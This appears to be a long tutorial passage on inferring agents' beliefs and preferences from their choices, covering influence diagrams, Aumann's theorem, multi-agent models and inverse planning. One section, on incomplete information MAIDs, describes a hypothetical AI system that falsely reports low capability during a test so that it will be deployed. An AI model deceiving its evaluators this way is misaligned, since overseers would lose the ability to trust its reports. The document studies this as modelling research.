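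This works only if money is worth the same to Ann with and without oil, and it may well not be. If she strikes oil she will be rich, but if the well is dry she may need all her money to pay her crew. The reweighted account's gain of 36 and loss of 56 assume that each unit of money is worth 0.6 to her when there is oil and 1.4 when there is none. If the same values apply to the bet, she stands to gain 18 or lose 98. With a 0.818 probability of oil, her average loss would be 3.1, so she declines the bet in both accounts.

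A bet can also change the situation it is supposed to measure. Ann might accept it as insurance, or refuse it because she suspects that Ben knows something about the field.

We could ask Ann how likely she thinks oil is. An honest answer of 0.82 would decide the matter, and Milch and Koller's method can use a statement about Ann's belief as evidence. But answering is itself an action, and if Ann hopes to buy the neighbouring plot cheaply, she has a reason to say that oil is unlikely.

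Paying her for accuracy doesn't remove the difficulty. Under a common scheme, a person who states a probability of r pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a probability q, and to whom money is worth the same either way, minimises the average penalty by stating q. If money is worth 0.6 to Ann with oil and 1.4 without, the best answer for her in the reweighted account is

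r = (0.818 × 0.6) / (0.818 × 0.6 + 0.182 × 1.4) = 0.659,

although her real probability is 0.818. She would give the same answer in the original account, in which money is worth the same to her either way. An unpaid report avoids this problem, but then Ben has to trust that Ann is honest and can put her own uncertainty into a number.

### Where Milch and Koller's method gets its answer

Ben didn't have to infer Ann's initial beliefs or her preferences when he used Milch and Koller's method, because the method takes both as given. The common prior sets her initial probability for oil at 0.3, the same as his, and the influence diagram contains her utilities.

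Either assumption alone would rule out the reweighted account. If Ben knows only that Ann's prior is 0.3, he can work out how bad a dry well is for her relative to oil, as he did with the six plots. If he knows only that her utilities are 60 and −40, her rule of drilling only after positive tests implies a prior between 0.13 and 0.84. He could narrow this range by watching her choose at different stakes, as in the first table.

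Preference nodes relax the assumption about utilities but not the one about the prior. Ben can allow for Ann's loss being 2, 40 or 56, but he can't include the reweighted account as it stands, because PEL can't give her a prior of 0.5 while giving him one of 0.3. If that account is true, he can still learn utilities that fit her behaviour perfectly, because a prior of 0.3 with a gain of 60 and a loss of 40 predicts the same choices throughout the table as her actual beliefs and preferences. Ben would therefore predict her choices correctly but be wrong about how sure she is, and those choices would never reveal his mistake.

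### How rational is the agent?

So far Ben has assumed that Ann tries to maximise her expected utility, perhaps with some slips. If he also has to infer how well she turns what she wants into action, he has a third unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this unknown a *planner*, a function that takes the agent's rewards and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases, false beliefs and limits of foresight.

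Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, and so can already predict everything the agent does. Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function, because for any policy there is a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives.

At least four combinations fit Ann's rule of drilling only after a positive test:

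| What Ann wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Oil, and no dry wells | she takes the best action |
| Dry wells, and no oil | she takes the worst action |
| Nothing at all | she follows the rule out of habit |
| To drill after positive tests and not after negative ones, for its own sake | she takes the best action |

Ben can't rule out the second row by watching Ann in other situations. If we reverse all her utilities and also have her choose the worst action instead of the best, her choices stay the same in every situation. The usual ambiguity about rewards is different. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if an agent is known to be optimal, watching it in a wide enough range of environments can resolve that ambiguity, except for the scale and zero point of the rewards.

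The last three rows seem absurd, but a preference for simple explanations gives Ben little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose we have the shortest program that outputs any planner and rewards that together fit Ann's policy. With a few more lines, we can run this planner on these rewards to get the policy, then output a planner that always follows that policy, together with rewards of zero. The explanation that Ann wants nothing is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. Putting a minus sign in front of both the rewards and the planner also takes very little extra code. These arguments require a programming language in which such steps are short, as they are in most ordinary languages.

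Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people were willing to pay, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human choices would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds.

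The part they prove is damaging enough, because it means an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a set of preferences from its exact opposite. The conjecture is less certain. If the shortest description of Ann's rule works by maximising expected profit, the program for the Ann who wants nothing has to calculate that profit as an intermediate step. An observer who examined the program would find the calculation, but would still need a reason to call profit her preference.

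Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that supply such a reason *normative assumptions*. They concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational, and observation alone can't establish them. One very strong normative assumption is that Ann maximises expected utility. Evans and colleagues made a weaker one, allowing for procrastination and temptation but not for an agent who always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that still weaker assumptions will be enough, and mention an early attempt in which the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

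Ben can use any of the four rows to predict Ann's choices, but to act on her behalf he needs to know which row is correct. When he drills for her while she is away, he should look for oil if the first row is correct and avoid it if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem implying that, without assumptions about the planner, any policy he adopts on her behalf could turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

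### Agents who do well in many environments

A more encouraging result applies to agents known to be competent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that the observer knows the agent's utilities and can see how its policy changes when somebody changes the environment. They prove that the observer can then recover the environment's probabilities and causal structure.

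The changes are *interventions*, which alter one variable from outside and leave the mechanisms behind the others alone. Suppose Ann has no test result. With probability α, the licensing office exchanges her plot for one that is certain to have oil. It tells her α, but not whether it has made the exchange. If she gave the original plot a probability of p, she now gives oil a probability of α + (1 − α)p. Ben knows that she drills above 0.4. If he finds that she starts to drill when α reaches 0.143, he can solve

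0.143 + (1 − 0.143)p = 0.4

and get p = 0.3. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the proof with a similar example about a choice between two medical treatments. The full argument repeats this step with many mixtures of interventions, and each point at which the agent switches actions gives one more probability.

Ben gets the threshold of 0.4 from Ann's utilities. If he wrongly believed they were 36 and −56, he would use a threshold of 0.61 and conclude from the same switching point that p was 0.54.

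Richens and Everitt's theorem has several other conditions:

- The agent makes a single decision, which affects its utility directly and doesn't change any of the other variables on which the utility depends. Drilling qualifies, but buying a test and then drilling does not.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about them.
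- The agent does well under every mixture of *local* interventions on every variable, and knows which one is in force. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing or reversing its value. Interventions that hide some of the agent's usual observations also count.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes how widely the profits vary but never their average.

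If the agent is optimal, the observer can exactly recover the arrows and probabilities for everything that influences the utility. If the agent sometimes falls short of the best policy by up to δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the observer may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also checked this in simulations of 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

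They expected that the restriction on what the decision can influence would not be essential. A later paper, listed in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), claims in its title that robust agents learn causal models "even under mediation", meaning when the decision affects utility through other variables.

The observer recovers a model of the real environment. Ann can do well after every exchange of plots only if she acts on roughly correct probabilities, so her behaviour has to reflect them. If she chooses badly because of false beliefs, she doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Ben therefore can't use the theorem to find out whether she is mistaken or wants something unusual. Levine adds that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, even in principle.

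Richens and colleagues later kept the environment fixed and varied the goal instead. Their agent can see the full state of its environment, and the observer gives it goals that consist of up to n steps. Often the agent has to choose between two incompatible ways of succeeding, and its choice shows which one is more likely to work. From enough of these choices, the observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

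√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where δ is the largest share by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.5 and goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent is optimal. If it succeeds only half as often as it could, the error is still at most 0.14. But an agent that can plan only for the very next step reveals nothing about these probabilities, even if it does so perfectly.

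If Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does well according to its own model, rather than in reality, the same procedure returns that model, and so the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. This comes closest to what Ben wants. He would have to know Ann's goals, set her many different ones, and assume that she pursues each reasonably well given her beliefs.

An observer with less control gets less precise answers. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that an AI system acts on a causal model of the world and derives bounds on what its behaviour reveals about its choices in new environments. Even where exact recovery is possible in theory, it may require many observations. Richens and Everitt's proof assumes the observer can look up the agent's exact policy under any intervention, while Ben only sees whether Ann drills. Levine lists the number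 of such observations needed as an open problem.

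## What changes when several agents decide, or start from different beliefs?

Milch and Koller's method could not handle cases where Ann gains by misleading Ben. In that example, buying Ben's plot was worth 30 to her, and he would sell only if she left her own land alone and he thought oil less than 20 per cent likely. Ann can calculate the expected utility of each action once she knows Ben's decision rule. But his best rule depends on hers, so the modeller can't work out either rule first.

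Game theorists look instead for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of rules, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own. In this example, both owners have to act partly at random. Suppose that after a positive test, Ann leaves her land alone with probability x. When Ben sees her not drilling, he gives oil a probability of

(0.03 + 0.27x) / (0.59 + 0.41x),

which is exactly 0.2 if x is about 0.47. He is then indifferent between selling and keeping his plot. If he sells with probability 0.862, Ann is indifferent too, because bluffing is worth 0.862 × 30 = 25.9 to her, the same as drilling.

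Ben can still learn something when Ann doesn't drill, but his probability for oil falls only to 0.2, rather than to 0.051 as it would if she never bluffed. How far he can trust her inaction depends on how much she could gain by bluffing. If his plot were worth less than 25.9 to her, she would drill after every positive test, even if he were certain to sell.

Learning preferences also becomes harder. How often Ann bluffs depends on the price at which Ben is willing to sell, not on her stakes. If his plot were worth 50 to her, she would still bluff 47 per cent of the time, and only his selling rate would change, to 52 per cent. An observer who treated her bluffs as noisy choices and fitted her utilities to them would misjudge what she wants.

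### Several equilibria

Suppose Ann and Ben own plots on the same field, have the same utilities and have seen the same test result. Each must drill now or wait. An owner who waits can watch the other's well and drill later if it strikes oil, but if both wait, their leases expire. After a positive test, drilling now is worth 25.9, while waiting is worth 0.659 × 60 = 39.5 if the other owner drills and nothing otherwise. After a negative test, neither drills.

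A banker who hasn't seen the test notices that Ann is waiting. He can't see Ben's plot. What he should conclude depends on which equilibrium the owners are in:

| What the owners do after a positive test | Banker's probability for oil if Ann waits |
|---|---|
| Ann drills and Ben waits | 0.05 |
| Ben drills and Ann waits | 0.30 |
| Each drills with probability 0.65 | 0.17 |

In every row, both owners maximise expected utility given what the other does, so the banker can't work out which row to use just by assuming that they are rational. If he thinks the first two rows are equally likely, he gets a probability of 0.21, but he needs some other reason to think so, perhaps how the two owners have behaved before. Gal and Pfeffer note that when there are several equilibria, the standard exact algorithms pick one arbitrarily, so software can make this choice without the user noticing.

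*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses *refinements*, extra conditions that exclude some equilibria. One common condition excludes equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out. But the first two rows of the table are mirror images, so a condition that treats the owners alike can't exclude one and keep the other.

### Multi-agent influence diagrams

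Milch and Koller's 2000 paper left open how to find equilibria, a problem they took up in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001). A *multi-agent influence diagram*, or MAID, is an influence diagram in which each decision or utility node belongs to a particular agent.

In their first example, Bob's tree blocks his neighbour Alice's view of the ocean. Alice can poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick and can call a tree doctor. Alice sees whether the doctor comes, then decides whether to build a patio.

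Koller and Milch say that one decision *strategically relies* on another if finding the best rule for the first may require knowing the rule for the second. Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's, because he sees whether the tree is sick, and how it got sick doesn't affect whether it will survive. Alice's decision about the poison relies on his, because a doctor might save the tree. The modeller can therefore work out Bob's rule first, then Alice's rule for the patio, and finally her rule for the poison.

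An agent who sees another's action may still need to know the rule behind it. In a simple card game, one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player's decision relies on the first player's, as Ben's does on Ann's.

Koller and Milch test for strategic reliance using only the diagram's arrows, much as d-separation tests for conditional independence. Decisions that rely on each other, directly or through other decisions, form a group that the modeller has to solve together. The algorithm solves one group at a time, each after the groups it relies on.

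This can save a lot of computation. In another of Koller and Milch's examples, landowners on both sides of a new road choose what to build as the road advances from north to south. Each owner can see what stands immediately to the north, and cares about what is built on the neighbouring plots and the one across the road. With four plots and three types of building, a table of all combinations of the owners' complete plans would have about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Their algorithm splits the problem into pairs of owners facing each other, and it solved a road with 34 plots in an hour and 21 minutes. But it returns one equilibrium and doesn't show whether there are others.

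Once the modeller has chosen an equilibrium, each decision becomes a chance node with the equilibrium rule as its probability table, as with a single decision-maker. The result is an ordinary Bayesian network. In the bluffing example, an observer can calculate from it that Ann gets a positive test, bluffs and succeeds in buying Ben's plot with probability 0.41 × 0.468 × 0.862 = 0.17.

CreateNode works on this network too, but rounding can change whether a formula with a threshold is true. In equilibrium, Ben's probability for oil is exactly 0.2 when Ann doesn't drill, because otherwise he wouldn't be willing to choose at random. The formula Bel{Ben, 2, ≥ 0.2}(Oil = yes), where stage 2 comes after he has watched her plot, should therefore be true in that case. But it comes out false if the software rounds Ann's bluffing rate to 0.468, and true if the rate is 0.469.

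### Can people with the same prior agree to disagree?

The calculations so far assume a common prior. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have seen completely different evidence. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

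Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still have different ones. Aumann shows this with an example of four equally likely states, retold here with agents named Ann and Ben.

| State | Oil? | States Ann considers possible | States Ben considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | no | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | no | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | yes | 3, 4 | 4 |

Suppose the true state is 1. Ann gives oil a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/3. Ann knows that Ben's figure is 1/3, since it is the same in states 1 and 2. Ben knows that Ann's figure is 1/2, since it is the same in every state. But Ben can't rule out state 3, where Ann would think that his figure might be 1. So he doesn't know that she knows his figure, and the two can disagree.

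If they talk, the disagreement disappears. Ben announces his probability of 1/3, so Ann learns that the state isn't 4. If the state were 3, she would now be certain there was no oil. So when she announces that her probability is still 1/2, Ben can rule out state 3, and his own probability rises to 1/2.

For the proof, let C be the smallest set of states that Ann and Ben commonly know to contain the true one. C consists of whole cells of Ann's, and if her posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value q in each of them. P(oil | C) is an average of her posteriors in these cells, so it also equals q. By the same argument, Ben's posterior equals P(oil | C), so the two posteriors are equal.

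PEL has the features this proof requires. If it is common knowledge between Ann and Ben that she gives oil a probability of 0.7 and he gives it 0.4, no PEL model can represent their situation, whatever evidence the modeller lets them see. An observer who uses PEL must conclude that somebody is misreporting a probability or that the figures aren't common knowledge.

Aumann was unsure what to make of the result. He cites John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. On this view, any difference in probabilities should come from different information, and people who exchange their opinions should end up agreeing. But Aumann also says that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He considers this inconclusive as evidence against Harsanyi, because each person may suspect the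 other of systematic bias.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their prior probabilities. Savage's theory derives both separately for each person, so it gives no reason to treat utilities and probabilities differently. A defender of the common prior has to explain why Ann may care more than Ben about a dry well but may not start out more optimistic about finding oil.

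Another objection is that there may never have been a time when Ann and Ben both knew nothing and held the same prior distribution. According to *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, if the model only represents people's present beliefs about each other, this earlier stage is meaningless, and so is the assumption of a common prior. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) answer this objection by restating versions of the assumption as conditions on people's present beliefs alone.

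Hanson (2006) argues that rational people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Suppose Ben learns that he is pessimistic about oil only because of an accident of upbringing unrelated to geology. He would then find it hard to maintain that his pessimism is a better guide than Ann's optimism. The argument gives rational people a reason to correct their priors, but an observer can't assume that real people have done so.

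Even a shared prior may not be enough to guarantee agreement. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof that the usual wording of the theorem leaves out. One is that the people have common knowledge of which prior they share. Another is that they have common knowledge that each of them updates it by conditioning. If Ann and Ben both started with a probability of 0.3 but Ann isn't sure that Ben did, the theorem doesn't apply.

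An observer rarely has enough evidence to tell whether agents share a common prior. If two agents agree about which states are possible, a modeller can replace a finite model in which their priors differ with a larger one in which they share a prior. The larger model can reproduce their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any chosen level. A few statements about who believes what therefore can't refute the common prior assumption. But the larger model may need many additional states that correspond to nothing the agents have experienced.

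### What has to replace the common prior

When agents have a common prior, that distribution and their observation sets determine everything Ann believes about Ben's beliefs. If Ann instead starts with a probability of 0.5 for oil and Ben with 0.3, the modeller also has to decide whether Ben knows her prior, whether she thinks he knows it, and so on. These questions form an infinite hierarchy, and the answer at one level doesn't determine the answer at the next.

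An observer who gives up the common prior can still draw conclusions. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that "anything can happen" without it. If Ann's prior is 0.5 and everybody knows this, Ben can calculate what she will believe after each test result and what she will do. He only has to use her prior when he predicts her action, and his own when he infers something about the oil from that action.

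### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer's *networks of influence diagrams* organise these beliefs as a collection of mental models. Each model is a MAID, called a *block*, and one block represents reality. A *Mod node* inside a block gives the probabilities that one agent assigns to the blocks another agent might be using to make a decision. Those blocks can also contain Mod nodes, and the network can loop back to an earlier block to represent "I think that you think that I think" without listing infinitely many levels.

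In Gal and Pfeffer's baseball example, two managers decide at the same time. Alice can tell a runner to steal a base, and Bob can call a pitch-out, which makes the runner easier to catch but hurts his team if nobody runs. When Alice's team is leading, she has the following expected utilities, and Bob's are the same with the signs reversed.

| | Bob calls a pitch-out | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's runner steals | −26 | −4 |
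| Alice's runner stays | 10 | 0 |

Stealing is worse for Alice whatever Bob does, so she should keep her runner where he is, and Bob should not call a pitch-out. (Gal and Pfeffer report other equilibria for this game and its variants, but these don't follow from their payoffs.)

Now suppose that experts have advised Alice to steal and Bob to call a pitch-out. Bob thinks there is a 0.7 chance that Alice will follow the advice and a 0.3 chance that she will work out her best move. His Mod node for her decision therefore assigns 0.7 to a block in which she always steals and 0.3 to the main block. His expected utility is 0.7 × 26 − 0.3 × 10 = 15.2 with a pitch-out and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 without one, so he calls it. In the main block Alice does work out her best move, which is not to steal.

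The same device can represent conflicting beliefs about facts. In another version, Bob is certain that the runner is slow but 80 per cent sure that Alice thinks the runner is fast. If the runner were fast, stealing would be her best move. With the same payoffs, Bob should again call a pitch-out, although he would not call one if he knew that Alice also thought the runner was slow. An observer who sees the pitch-out and assumes that the managers agree about the runner will misunderstand Bob's reasons.

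An agent can also have a Mod node for its own decision. This lets Gal and Pfeffer separate an agent's *best response*, which is what it should do given its beliefs, from its *actually played* strategy. In their example, Bob knows that on the next pitch he will give in to the experts with probability 0.3, whatever he thinks best. If his best response is never to call a pitch-out, he will still call one with probability 0.3.

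This makes his calls weaker evidence of his beliefs. Suppose a spectator thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob expects a steal. If Bob always chose his best response, a pitch-out would prove that he expected a steal. If he gives in to the experts three times in ten, a pitch-out raises the probability only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.77.

People who foresee their own mistakes can also change their earlier decisions. Gal and Pfeffer describe a toothpaste company whose executives know that advertising will make them too optimistic about sales and lead them to produce too much, so the company may do better not to advertise. The network can also represent the version of Ann who expects that, once she has hired a crew, she will drill whatever the test shows.

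### Guessing what the opponent thinks

Gal and Pfeffer tested their approach on repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each move with probability one third is the only equilibrium, and it guarantees an average result of zero. To do better, a player has to predict the opponent's moves, and good opponents try to hide their patterns.

Their player, here called Bob, starts with a program that predicts Alice's next move from past rounds. If the prediction is rock, he can play paper. But if Alice expects this, she will play scissors, and if Bob expects that, he will play rock. If Alice expects rock, she will play paper. Alice has only three moves, so deeper reasoning repeats them, and the network needs blocks for only a few levels. Bob learns during the match how likely Alice is to be reasoning at each level, then plays his best response.

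Gal and Pfeffer's player faced each of the ten best programs from an earlier competition in ten matches of 3,000 rounds, and won every match. It did best against programs that predicted a single next move from past patterns and didn't account for the possibility that the opponent was modelling them. It also beat programs that tried to double-guess or triple-guess their opponents.

The conditions favoured the new player in two ways. Gal and Pfeffer let the other programs use only the last 100 rounds, although their own player used just four. They also stopped Iocaine Powder, the competition's winner, from switching to the equilibrium strategy when it was losing, because the switch would have prevented them from finding out whether their player could learn how the program reasoned. Iocaine Powder could have limited its losses by switching, so the result doesn't show that the new player would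 have won the original competition.

Winning also doesn't prove that the inferred levels were correct. A player who correctly predicts scissors more often than chance can profit even if the opponent chose scissors for some other reason. The test is stronger evidence that such models can predict strategic opponents than that they can recover those opponents' beliefs.

### Types that mix beliefs and preferences

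Gal and Pfeffer also object that a player's type in a Bayesian game merges facts about the world with facts about the player's mind. In poker, a type would combine the cards a player holds with her opinion of how often her opponent bluffs.

In a Bayesian game, players' types can obscure whether they differ in beliefs or in preferences, because the modeller has to average any disputed chance event into the payoffs. Suppose drilling has a payoff of 25.9 for one type of Ann. She may give oil a probability of 0.659 and stand to lose 40 on a dry well, or give it a probability of 0.5 and stand to lose 8.3. The payoff is the same in both cases, but if the loss rose to 70, she would stop drilling only in the second.

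A network of influence diagrams puts the probability and the loss in separate nodes. It can represent exactly the same games, sometimes in exponentially less space, but it gives the observer no new evidence. Two blocks with different beliefs and compensating utilities can still produce identical choices, as in the reweighted account of Ann.

### Stopping at a finite depth

Some models avoid equilibria and infinite hierarchies by assuming that agents reason about each other only to a limited depth. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) describes one agent that acts repeatedly in an environment it can't fully see. In an *interactive POMDP*, the agent also has beliefs about which model describes each of the other agents. *Interactive influence diagrams* represent the same idea as a graph, with a node whose values are candidate models of another agent. These models may in turn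 contain simpler models of the first agent.

The modeller solves the simplest models first and works upwards. In the bluffing example, this gives:

| Depth | Agent and what it expects | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ann ignores Ben's reaction | drill only after a positive test |
| 1 | Ben expects Ann to follow the depth-0 rule | sell if she doesn't drill |
| 2 | Ann expects Ben to follow the depth-1 rule | never drill |
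| 3 | Ben expects Ann to follow the depth-2 rule | keep the plot |
| 4 | Ann expects Ben to follow the depth-3 rule | drill only after a positive test |

Each depth of reasoning has a definite answer, so the modeller doesn't have to choose between equilibria. But the observer has to know how deeply Ann reasons. When she doesn't drill, his probability for oil should be 0.051 if she reasons at depth 0 or 4, and 0.30 if she reasons at depth 2.

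He could keep several candidates and update their probabilities as he watches. This works well if one of them is correct, but can be badly misleading if none is. Suppose he considers only the depth-0 and depth-2 rules for Ann and allows a 5 per cent chance of a slip on each occasion. In reality she plays the equilibrium and drills after 53 per cent of positive tests. After 100 positive tests that he later gets to see, she has drilled 53 times and held back 47 times. The odds in favour of depth 0 have been multiplied by

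(0.95 / 0.05)⁵³⁻⁴⁷ = 19⁶,

or about 47 million. He is now practically certain of a rule that predicts drilling 95 per cent of the time.

Bayes' rule compares only the candidate models on the list, so a model can have a high posterior and still predict poorly. The observer can detect this by checking how often the most probable model predicts correctly. He can also add a candidate that drills at random half the time, which would overtake both others on this evidence. Suryadi and Gmytrasiewicz's method of modifying an existing diagram is another way to extend the list.

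### Agents who misunderstand the game

These interactions are harder to interpret if the agents are mistaken about the game itself. In 2025, Foxabbott and colleagues introduced *incomplete information MAIDs* to model this. The model contains a set of possible MAIDs and, for each one, the probabilities that every agent assigns to the members of the set. Because each member specifies beliefs about the others, a small set can represent an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about one another's beliefs, without requiring the agents to share a common prior.

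One example is a test of an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports either high or low capability, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the true capability and wants to deploy the system only if its report is honest. But the system wrongly believes that the human sees only the report and that the human wants to avoid deploying highly capable systems. It also believes that the human shares these beliefs about the test.

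The system wants to be deployed and has a false belief about the human, so it always reports low capability. If its capability really is low, the report is true and the human deploys it. If its capability is high, the human sees that the report is false and refuses. An observer who assumed that the system understood the test might conclude that it didn't want to be deployed, because it told a lie that was certain to be discovered.

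Two MAIDs are enough to represent this example, one for the real test and one for the test the system imagines. The human is certain that the first MAID is correct, while the system is certain that the second is correct and that the human agrees. No common prior can produce these beliefs.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that every finite model with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium, but they think the equilibrium is often a poor prediction here. The human never believes in the imagined test, so an equilibrium can assign any behaviour, even random behaviour, to a human who does. The system would then expect, without reason, that the human would act irrationally, even though it believes that they both understand the test.

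They therefore propose a solution that works upwards from a finite depth, as interactive POMDPs do. At the lowest level, the system believes that the human expects an honest report. In the imagined test, the human's best response is to deploy whenever the report is "low", so the system always reports low capability. The real human foresees this and deploys only if the report is true. Each agent now acts optimally given its own beliefs and expects the other to do the same. But the result depends on what the modeller assumes at the lowest level, and an observer who sees only the false report can't check whether the system believed the human expected honesty.

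## Do such inferences match how people judge other minds?

People infer what others believe and want from how they act. Psychologists can compare these inferences with a model's inferences from the same actions. If the two agree, people may be assuming, as the model does, that others act more or less rationally.

Jern and Kemp made this comparison with their shape game, in which a card may hide some of the shapes that a player is trying not to match. Fifteen students played the game, then went through records of other players' games and rated after each round how likely each of the three cards was. Their ratings correlated at 0.95 with the probabilities from a model in which the player always maximises her expected score. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) The correlation was 0.45 for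 a purely logical model, which only rules out cards that contradict the record. The students became more confident even after rounds that ruled out no cards.

In one record, the player matched a shape that only one of the three cards would have hidden from her. The model assigned a probability of 1 to her having that card. The students also favoured that card, but less strongly, and several wrote that she might have made a mistake. The model excludes this possibility because it assumes a perfect player.

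A second experiment, about what a player values, gave a correlation of 0.92. *A decision network account of reasoning about other people's choices* (Jern and Kemp, 2015) reports four further experiments on predicting choices and inferring goals and knowledge from them. Decision networks, also called influence diagrams, again explained the data better than the alternatives.

### Planning in reverse

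Choosing a shape takes one step, but people often follow plans with many steps. *Inverse planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009, *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*) starts with a model of how an agent plans, given its beliefs and goals. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer, from the agent's actions, the beliefs and goals that could have produced them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) inferred beliefs and desires together in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states *theory of mind*.

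*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student who leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had hoped to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appears. A rule that treats the place where a person ends up as his goal would instead infer that he wanted Korean food.

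For a single action a, write b₀ and b₁ for the agent's beliefs before and after looking around, g for its desires, o for what it sees and s for the actual situation. Then

P(b₀, b₁, g, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, g) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, g, s).

The last factor is the observer's prior. The others describe what the agent can see from its position, how it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and how it acts on them. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent is noisily rational and incurs a small penalty for every step.

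This simplified version uses invented numbers. Suppose the extra walking on the detour lowers the student's utility by 3, wherever he ends up eating. Ben, who is watching, thinks the student gets either 5 or 20 more utility from Mexican food than from Korean, and that the student puts the probability that the Mexican truck is behind the building at either 0.2 or 0.8. Ben initially treats the four combinations as equally likely and uses β = 1.

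| Preference for Mexican food | Student's probability for the truck | Expected gain from the detour | Probability that he makes it | Ben's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

Seeing the detour raises Ben's probability that the student expected to find the truck from 0.5 to 0.67. If Ben then learns that the student only slightly prefers Mexican food, the probability rises to 0.86, because a slight preference explains the walk only if the student was fairly confident. The two middle rows stay equally probable. A student who strongly prefers Mexican food but thinks the truck is unlikely to be there takes the same walk as one who slightly prefers it and expects to find the truck, so only Ben's prior can make one explanation more probable than the other.

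### Food trucks in the laboratory

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues analysed 16 people's ratings of 73 short animations like the one with the student. Participants rated how much the walker liked each truck and what he had initially believed was in the far parking space. In the second experiment, 176 people saw a walker's path but not the food carts. They knew which carts he preferred and that his two favourites might be closed, and had to work out where each cart was.

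Suppose he looks north, then west, then returns north to eat without checking the east. His second choice must be in the north, because he kept looking after seeing it but was willing to come back. His favourite must be in the west and closed. If it were open, he would have stayed there, and if it were not in the west, he would have gone on to look in the east. Ben's question about the oil calls for the same kind of inference.

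Baker and colleagues compared their full model with two simplified versions and with a rule that predicts ratings directly from the direction of movement. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
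| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Rule based on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model predicted desire ratings better than belief ratings. For belief ratings it did no better than the movement rule, which does not represent a mind. The rule had ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, so it captured little beyond the difference between high and low ratings. It also needed a new set of 48 weights for the second experiment, where it did much worse than the full model. The belief ratings alone are therefore weaker evidence for inverse planning than the fact that one model could predict all three kinds of judgement.

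The correlation of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between seven types of animation, such as those in which the walker goes straight to the near truck or checks the far space and comes back. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had almost no correlation with people's desire ratings. Belief ratings varied more with the layout of the scene, and the model predicted some of that variation. Baker and colleagues also left out five animations in which the walker's path made no sense for a rational agent, so the correlations don't show how people interpret such behaviour.

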